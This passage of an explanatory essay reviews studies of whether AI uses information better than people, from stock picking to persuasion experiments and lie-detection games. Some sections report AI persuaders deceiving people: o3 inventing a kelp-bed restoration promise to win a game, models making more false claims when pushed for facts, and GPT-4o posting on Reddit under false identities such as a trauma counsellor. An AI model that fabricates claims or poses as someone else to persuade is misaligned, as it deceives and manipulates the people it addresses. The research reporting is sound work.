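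Each quarter the model sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. It replaced a fund's weak holdings with similar shares from a better group where it could. It sold especially bad holdings and put the money into an index fund, which tracks the market. It had to keep the fund's general character, including its risk level and number of shares. After recording the result, the researchers reset the portfolio to the manager's real holdings for the next quarter. The model changed about half of the holdings each time, according to Walsh (2025) in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*.

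The researchers measured success by alpha, the return above that of a benchmark of comparable investments. If a fund returns 9% and its benchmark returns 8%, its alpha is one percentage point, or $10 million on a fund of $1 billion. The average manager earned $2.8 million of alpha a quarter. The model's changes added $17.1 million to that, making the total about seven times what the manager had achieved. Over the lifetimes of the funds, the model beat 93% of managers.

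This design is close to the measure of unused value from the previous section. It takes a person's decisions and measures how much better they could have been with data that the person also had. The model got its advantage from ordinary facts, relying mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume. DeHaan called the result "information hiding in plain sight" in an interview with McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager that crushed 93%*.

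It is less clear that the managers could have found it. Walsh's claim that any firm could have done the work before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts seems too strong for the early years. Leo Breiman introduced the random forest in its modern form in 2001, and the study covers more than a decade before that. Computers in 1990 were also far slower than those that took hours or days to train the model. Managers could have used simpler formulas, and researchers had been writing about the unusual returns of small companies since 1981. But if much of the gain came from complicated combinations of simple variables, as Walsh's account suggests, those formulas would have captured only part of it. Managers therefore missed the $17.1 million partly because analysts were expensive and partly because nobody yet had the method.

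Studies of this kind can also accidentally give the model information from the future. An earlier random forest had predicted the errors in analysts' forecasts, and trading on its predictions seemed to earn an alpha of 1.54% a month. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) found that the whole gain disappeared once such future information was removed. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes another study in which a coding error gave the algorithms future data. DeHaan's team trained on past data only and spent a year looking for mistakes because the result seemed too large. That makes a leak less likely, but a gain this big still deserves independent replication.

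The gain would shrink if everyone used the model. One investor can beat a benchmark only if others fall short of it, so 3,337 funds could not all have earned the extra money at once. The researchers in effect tested each fund separately, as if no rival had the same tool. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the model.

In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) simulated a market of investors with neural networks. When advanced investors trade on their analysis of public records, prices begin to reflect that analysis, and investors who could not have done the analysis themselves can learn from the price. In the simulation, wider adoption of the better model reduced the benefit of upgrading to it by 44%, though real markets may differ.

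Competition of this kind matters less outside markets. For example, a better prediction of who will miss a court date is no less accurate when another court makes it too.

### When people are right to ignore the formula

People sometimes know things that no database contains. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The formula cannot use the broken leg unless someone has recorded it, and the event is too rare for past data to be much help.

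Some evidence of such knowledge comes from investment. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) describes an AI analyst that predicted share returns better than most human analysts. The AI did best where information was plentiful and easy to read, but humans did better where they needed to understand a company from the inside, for example when it was in financial distress or its value lay in things like patents and reputation. The AI and human analysts together also made far fewer extreme errors.

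Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, found that a model could predict the direction of 71% of mutual fund managers' trades from their past behaviour. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the trades that the model failed to predict tended to perform better, perhaps because managers made them after learning something that others had overlooked. If so, managers use their information well in a minority of trades, even though the average manager's results are modest.

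People may also have good reason to ignore some of the information available to them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people often do well with simple rules because complicated rules need more data than people have. Someone using one such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable cue and chooses the one that scores better. If the options tie, the person moves to the next most reliable cue, and ignores all the cues that come after the first difference.

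*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) tested this rule, take-the-best, on 20 problems, such as judging which of two cities has more homeless people. It compared the rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue its own weight. On the data used to set the weights, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%, even though take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. Because there were few examples, some of regression's weights reflected chance patterns in the data used to set them.

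People who know little about a subject can still predict well if what they recognise is related to the outcome. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds (2011) asked Turkish and English students to predict English football matches. The Turkish students knew very little about the teams and chose those whose names or cities they recognised. They did about as well as the English students, presumably because people abroad are more likely to have heard of successful clubs and big cities. Familiarity had misled the basketball fans because they already had better evidence.

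Whether a machine can gain from facts that people ignore therefore depends heavily on the number of past cases. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 methods of dividing money among investments with the rule of putting an equal amount in each, and found that none was consistently better. They estimated that the standard mathematical method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares reliably with 25 investments. DeHaan's model had far less history but could learn from thousands of companies at once, and the bail model had records of hundreds of thousands of defendants.

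## Did GPT-4 use personal details better than human debaters did?

Neither a human debater nor a language model has records of past debates that show how useful it is to know that an opponent is 43 and votes Republican. But the model was trained on a vast amount of argument by people of every age and party, so it may have learned which arguments tend to convince which people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, 2025) tested whether that helps, using a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Newer models have long since overtaken that version, but the experiment is still the natural place to start because it had all four groups needed for a full comparison on the same data: humans and GPT-4, each with and without personal data.

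### How the debates worked

The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States to debate online. Each participant filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The software then matched them at random with another participant or with GPT-4, picked one of 30 topics, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and assigned them a side to argue, whatever they believed. In half the groups, the opponent could see the participant's six survey answers. The researchers sorted the topics into three levels by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 groups.

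Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier working paper on the first 820 participants, describes the procedure in detail. Before learning which side they would argue, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers counted any movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

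GPT-4's short instructions limited it to one or two sentences per round. When it had the survey answers, the instructions also marked political orientation as important and told it to use the facts "astutely" without ever mentioning them.

### What 81% higher odds means

GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive opponent. People who faced it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who faced a human without data. The 95% confidence interval ran from 26.0% to 160.7%. The working paper, which put this figure at 81.7%, also gives results for the other groups:

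| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human without data | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% | 0.31 |
| Human with data | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% | 0.38 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

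An 81% rise in the odds is smaller than an 81% rise in the number of people persuaded. If an ordinary human opponent persuades 30% of people, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, so GPT-4 with personal details would persuade 44%.

The article also reports that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. This is the same result in another form, since winning 1.812 times for every loss means winning 1.812 out of every 2.812 contests that aren't tied, or 64.4%. The confidence interval converts to 56% to 72%. The conversion is exact only when there are two possible outcomes, such as agreeing or not. On a very fine scale without ties, the same odds would mean winning about 60% of the time.

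Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are* and Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* both wrongly reported that GPT-4 was about 64% more persuasive than humans. In the example above, a rise from 30% to 44% would make GPT-4 46% more persuasive, and that figure would change with the starting rate.

Opinions moved little on average. People moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's position on the five-point scale after debates between humans without data, and 0.14 points towards it after debates with GPT-4 with data. In every other group, the average movement was away from the opponent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote an argument for their own side before reading the other one. So the advantage of GPT-4 with data was about a third of a point, and much of it came from keeping people from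 moving further away from their opponent's position.

### Whether the data made the difference

GPT-4 beat the human baseline by a statistically significant margin with personal data but not without it. This doesn't show that the data made the difference. Suppose GPT-4 had raised the odds by 45% with data and 40% without. Given the size of this experiment, the p-values would have been just under 0.05 and about 0.08. Only the first result would be significant, even though the data had hardly mattered. *The difference* (Gelman, 2005) points out that researchers often make this mistake. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) advises comparing the two effects directly in a single test.

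In the working paper, GPT-4's odds of persuading were about 50% higher with personal details than without them (1.817 divided by 1.213), with a p-value of 0.04. This is direct evidence of an information gain, but not strong evidence, because each group had only 150 debates.

GPT-4 used personal details better than people did if it gained more from having them. Statisticians call the difference between the two gains the interaction. Salvi and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 exploited personal information "far more effectively than humans", but the main text of their working paper reports no test of the interaction. This omission is common; according to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, biologists who compared how males and females responded to a treatment tested the interaction only 29% of the time.

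Personal details multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.50 and the humans' odds by 0.83, a ratio of about 1.8. (The resemblance to the headline figure is a coincidence.) A rough 95% interval for this ratio, estimated from the published intervals, runs from about 1.0, which would mean no difference, to about 3.2, and the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05. Part of the gap comes from the humans' apparent loss, which may well be noise. If personal details made no difference to the humans, the best estimate of GPT-4's advantage in using the details falls to 1.5.

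GPT-4 probably used the six facts better than these debaters did, but the evidence is weak because the result is barely statistically significant.

The findings on opinion strength need the same caution. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* that GPT-4 with data did especially well on topics where people held weaker opinions, and that its advantage was smaller and not significant where opinions were strong. But each condition had only about 50 debates at each level of opinion strength. The working paper also sorts the topics oddly, placing abortion and the death penalty among those with the weakest opinions and school uniforms among those with the strongest. The researchers relied on ratings from 20 online workers per topic, and these ratings matched the participants' own strength of opinion very poorly.

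### Why the humans may have gained nothing

As an example of how GPT-4 used the data, Salvi told Dolan that when it supported a universal basic income, it argued to Republicans that the policy would help economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats that it would reduce inequality. Its style stayed the same with or without the data, and only its choice of arguments changed.

Many people could think of that adjustment, but these debaters had only four minutes for their whole opening argument. They had no training, and each could take part only once, so they couldn't learn from experience which facts were useful. The working paper mentions a payment of £2.50 but no reward for changing anyone's mind. The experiment didn't test experienced professional canvassers, who might have gained more from the same personal details.

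The debaters also had to defend positions they might not hold, which could have made the humans' arguments half-hearted. Salvi and colleagues checked whether people in human debates were more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned side. They found no significant effect, and the estimate was in the opposite direction.

Another possible problem is that about three in four people who debated GPT-4 realised they were talking to an AI. People who thought their opponent was an AI were more likely to change their minds, perhaps because losing to a machine is less embarrassing. Or they may have found an argument convincing and concluded that a machine had written it. Either way, this could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and humans. It matters less when comparing GPT-4 with and without personal details, since people faced an AI in both cases.

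### Using facts and finding them out

The researchers gave GPT-4 its six facts. Outside the laboratory, a persuader often has to find out what the other person knows and wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game that separates the skill of finding this out from the skill of using it to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extended the game. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. In these papers, "planning" theory of mind means using that understanding to change what someone does.

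In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on school lunches or AI regulation. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, while the target knows only five.

The researchers arranged the facts so that neither silence nor full honesty works. The target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, and would switch to another unwanted one if it knew everything. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and keep back two others. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

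(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of revealing neither of the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that the remaining picks include both useful facts. The result is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5%.

In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and which outcomes it liked or disliked. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask. The model was OpenAI's o3, in a version from April 2025. The human results against a computer program came from the 2025 study, in which 124 people played. The table shows how often persuaders won against three kinds of target:

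| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Human | 29% | 22% | −7 points |
| Computer program | o3 | 6% | 65% | +59 points |
| Person playing a role | Human | 34% | 35% | +1 point |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% | +15 points |
| Person with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% | +17 points |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | +51 points |

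### Against a program

The program answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It always chose the proposal that best fitted its values given what it knew, so rhetoric had no effect on it. Here o3's gain was far larger than the humans', and chance can't plausibly explain the difference (p below 0.001, with about 200 games in each group). An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern in 2025, winning 78% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and values but doing no better than chance when it couldn't.

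This is much stronger evidence than the GPT-4 debates that a model can get more out of the same facts than people can. But the 59 points also reflect o3's failure to get the facts for itself. In the hidden condition, o3 could have learned everything it needed by asking the program. A perfect player would have done that, won almost every game, and gained almost nothing from seeing the answers in advance.

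In the hidden games, humans asked an average of 6.1 questions and made 2.5 disclosures per game, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and made 5.3 disclosures, which is a poor strategy when two of the facts lose the game. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can work out which facts will persuade a target once it knows what is in the target's mind, but is bad at finding that out. They also mention other possible causes, such as weak planning over several steps or difficulty with such an unhelpful partner. The program could also miss disclosures, because it relied on another model to detect them. In a check of 74 messages from all the experiments, that model missed 8 of 34 disclosures.

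People who could see the target's knowledge and values asked 3.4 questions per game, even though the answers were already on their screens. Many of them may have ignored the information or not known how to use it. Some people won every game they played, while others won none. Their low average score is therefore weak evidence of what a capable person could do with practice.

### Against people

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as the targets. The researchers told them what to like and dislike, and paid them $1 each time they made the best choice for those values. Persuaders also earned $1 for each success. Human persuaders still gained only one point from seeing the target's knowledge and values, so a lack of reward is unlikely to fully explain why the debaters in the GPT-4 experiment gained nothing.

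o3 did far better in the hidden condition than it had against the program, winning 51% of games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. It hadn't become better at choosing facts. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after the same conversations, and o3 would have won just 2% of them. People sometimes volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals looked equally good to them they may have agreed to the persuader's choice to be helpful. The program always stuck with its first preference in a tie.

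o3 could persuade people without the information, so having the information helped it less. Its gain of 15 points was not statistically significant, and its gain did not differ significantly from the humans' (p = 0.40). With only 35 to 62 games in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

In the third experiment, people chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. o3 won 10 of 23 games in the hidden condition and 17 of 18 in the revealed one. These counts leave out most of the games, because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the survey. That removed 72% of o3's hidden games and 78% of its revealed ones. When they put the excluded games back, neither o3's gain from the revealed information nor its advantage over the humans' gain was significant.

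Targets could also change their minds about what mattered, and o3 could encourage this in many ways. In one hidden game about ocean energy, o3 told a target that 2% of the project's revenue would go toward restoring kelp beds and coral. This detail was not in the game's information, but the target asked a few more questions and then chose o3's proposal.

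## Does AI persuade by knowing the person or by knowing the subject?

o3's promise of kelp beds was a claim about the energy project and had nothing to do with who its target was. Persuaders can succeed by knowing the person or by knowing the subject. A car dealer might make a sale by knowing that a customer has three children and a long commute, or by knowing a lot about cars.

### Trials of personalised messages

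Early trials with language models gave mixed results on whether personalisation works. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), Sandra Matz and colleagues reported four studies in 2024 in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Almog Simchon and colleagues found much the same that year for political advertisements matched to personality. But when Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 tailor political messages to readers' demographics and politics, the messages were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later study in which heavily customised messages did no better than one basic argument.

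Meguellati and colleagues compared advertisements made by AI with ones made by human experts. In their first experiment, 400 people judged advertisements written for readers with one of two personality traits, openness or neuroticism. They preferred the AI's advertisements 51.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In the second, 800 people judged advertisements that made general appeals, such as to expert authority or the product's scarcity, and preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI therefore had an advantage only when the advertisements weren't tailored, the opposite of what we would expect if its strength were using personal data. The two experiments are loosely comparable at best, though, because the first tested only text and the second also used images.

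Two experiments from 2026 tested assistants that know something about their users. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, and then an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 argued against them. For some participants, the assistant used analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was warm, with praise and emojis. The most persuasive version was neutral and untailored. Tailoring and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive, and using both did no better than using neither.

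The assistant had the same arguments for everybody, so this experiment tested only whether using personal details to tailor how those arguments were presented made them more persuasive. In the previous section's debates, GPT-4 used such details to pick different arguments for Republicans and Democrats, which may be a better use of them.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered the earlier conversations or had a summary of a long survey about the user, while others had neither. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. But repeated use had more effect than personalisation did on how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they found it. The study didn't measure persuasion, but it gives little support to the idea that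 chatbots win people's confidence mainly by knowing about them.

Researchers can easily overestimate the effect of personalisation if they don't have a comparison group, as happened in a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In three experiments the chatbots tailored their answers to voters' stated preferences, and personalisation ranked as the most effective strategy in a later analysis. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise, and the difference in persuasion was not significant, according to Yazan and colleagues. The chatbots may have personalised most when talking to voters who were already more open to persuasion.

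### A much larger test

Most of these trials were too small to measure a modest effect precisely. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small to some of the most advanced available in May 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

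They personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Another was to train the model on earlier conversations together with these details and nine facts about each person, such as age, ideology and party. The third used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies, to predict from the same information which reply would persuade that person most. The system then sent that reply.

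Without personalisation, the conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added only 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment.

Three quite different methods of using personal data gave similarly small gains, which suggests that the data were of little use rather than that the models used them badly. Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as support for theories in which people differ only slightly in which messages persuade them. If the same argument works best on nearly everyone, even an ideal persuader gains little from knowing who is listening. Conversation may also make personal data redundant, because people who disagree with a policy often say why, and a model without the data can then respond to their reasons.

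Richer data might still help more. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that demographic facts are useful only if they matter to the person, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether people would have gained even less than 0.43 points from the same details.

### More facts, more persuasion

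Changing what the models said about the subject had a much larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on attending to the listener did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

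The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more. The average correlation was 0.77 (0.76 in an earlier preprint), and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, personalisation added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. By comparison, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 with other instructions.

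The correlation is uncertain because it compares averages for only eight strategies, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Telling a model to use facts may also change other things about its messages, such as their tone or organisation. But across all the conditions in the experiments, including different models and training methods, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

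When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, an automatic fact-checker rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, versus 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation they tested had about one inaccurate claim.

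The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. To persuade this way, a model has to produce plausible claims about a subject quickly, but it doesn't have to know the subject well.

### Champion debaters against AI

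If the number of claims matters this much, AI should be able to beat even people who argue for a living, because it writes much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Persuaders and listeners typed messages to each other, and the researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the three experiments on opinions they were again told to argue with facts.

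The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice, and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. They earned more for each conversation if they did well relative to the AI, and the best won prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The researchers also tested ordinary members of the public and the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

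| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI outperformed every individual person as well as the human average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and the best moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than the AI.

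The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 returned. They had eight hours to practise against the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in them. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length closed the gap. The debaters had originally written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a restricted version that wrote about 55 words per message in about 92 seconds. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval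 from −1.7 to +1.6.

The restricted AI had the same knowledge of the policies as the fast one, and the debaters had spent many hours researching them. Both sides had access to the facts about British policy, but the debaters couldn't recall them and type them out quickly enough. Lack of time might also stop a debater from using a one-page briefing on an opponent, but here the information was about the subject.

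Part of the shortage came from the chat software. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office could give its staff hundreds of prepared answers to paste in, which might narrow the gap. Besides reducing the number of facts, slowing the AI led listeners to rate its arguments as weaker and say they had learned less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, but these two ratings fell only about half as much, which suggests that the loss of information mattered most.

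The AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when it made 12 claims instead of 37, a drop of about 0.17 points per claim. That is slightly more than half the rate in the *Levers* study, as one would expect if later claims add less than earlier ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include the argument that moves a particular listener. If that is the reason, making many claims can substitute for having personal data, since a model that makes 37 claims can include both an argument suited to Republicans and one suited to Democrats. This might help explain why GPT-4 seemed to gain more from personal details in the earlier debates, where its replies were short and it had to choose which arguments to make.

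Listeners' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Debaters who check their facts may therefore be at a further disadvantage, because checking takes time and listeners don't reward it.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed for donations with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's instructions were again to provide facts, this time about what individual donations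 achieve.

### Why older studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Their search ended in May 2025, so it missed the newer models. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used single written messages instead of conversations. People can take their time writing a single message, so AI's speed helps it less. If speed is AI's main advantage, we would expect a tie in that case. The age of the models could also explain the tie, since some of the messages came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

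The results varied widely between studies, and Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation. AI did better in conversations once they accounted for the other factors. But their analysis deserves little weight, because it fitted several factors to only 12 results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4.

Speed may not be enough to give a weaker model an advantage over people. In *This House Debates AI*, the open model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time.

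### Whether people will listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid to read the persuader's messages, whereas voters and customers can ignore them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI's words cost almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people, so the saving is only about a quarter to a half.

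*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that success in experiments does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and sees no evidence of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has also said there is little evidence that anyone is using AI to persuade people maliciously at scale.

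The lack of such evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a shift of a few points among some voters would be hard to notice in an election result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with the public, but these reports don't show that the conversations persuade people.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch's (2026) best guess is that AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and reshaping what people care about. Linch bases this more on AI's apparently modest influence in the world than on the experiments, and doubts that we can learn much about larger donations from gifts of less than £1.

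Linch describes one case in which AI did better outside the laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly had GPT-4o write posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Its accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of users. In an OpenAI test where paid raters judged similar arguments, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile. On Reddit, the AI also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, which most experiments would not allow. Still, people who post on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

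The effects of a conversation also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign that wanted to change votes would therefore have to reach people shortly before the election or talk to them repeatedly.

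Personal data might be more useful for getting someone's attention than for persuading them. A text message that mentions the recipient's street or employer may be more likely to get a reply, even if those details add nothing to the conversation that follows. Experiments that pay people to take part in the conversation cannot detect this benefit.

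## Can AI learn more about people from the same text?

A campaign or a criminal often starts with only what a person has written and has to infer other things about them from it. In one of the most direct comparisons so far, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI does this better than people when both are given the same text.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a game in which a speaker knew a fact and was told either to state it honestly or to lie about it. People and 35 AI models read the same 5,060 conversations and guessed the fact. People were right 53% of the time and the best standard model about 57%. An open model, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after special training.

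These scores mean little without the chance level, which depends on how many answers were possible. Guessing would score 50% with two equally likely answers and 25% with four. The human result would be impressive with four answers, but it fits two better. With two answers, spotting a lie is the same as knowing the fact, and people are bad at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people average 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

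Another baseline in a game with liars is a reader who believes everyone. That reader will be right as often as the speakers are honest. If 53% of the speakers had instructions to tell the truth, that reader would have matched the human score.

If chance was 50%, people gained 3 percentage points from reading the conversations, the best standard model gained 7, and the trained model gained 24. An ideal reader would gain at least as much as the trained model, so the conversations contained at least 24 points' worth of usable information. People's information-use efficiency was therefore at most 13%, and the best standard model's was at most 29%.

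The gap between people and standard models is less impressive than it looks, because it is the difference between the average person and the best of 35 models. Even if all 35 were equally good, luck could put the top scorer as much as 1.5 points above the rest.

The trained model's lead is too large for luck to explain, but the model was trained on conversations with known answers, and the human readers presumably weren't. Labelled examples can help people a great deal too, as they did in the handwriting experiment, so the game doesn't show that people couldn't learn to see the same clues. The model may also have learned how volunteers lie when a researcher tells them to, which might not help much with a fraudster or a frightened witness.

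AISI had reported a more dramatic result a year earlier. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secret information, based on games with 16,000 people. But the AI took part in the conversations, and participants had a reason to keep quiet if they thought their partner was an AI. A model could therefore succeed by seeming human or asking good questions, as well as by interpreting the answers well. If it got people to say more, it had more information to work with than its human rival, so we can't tell from this result which of them would learn more from the same text.

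### Personality from likes, home towns from posts

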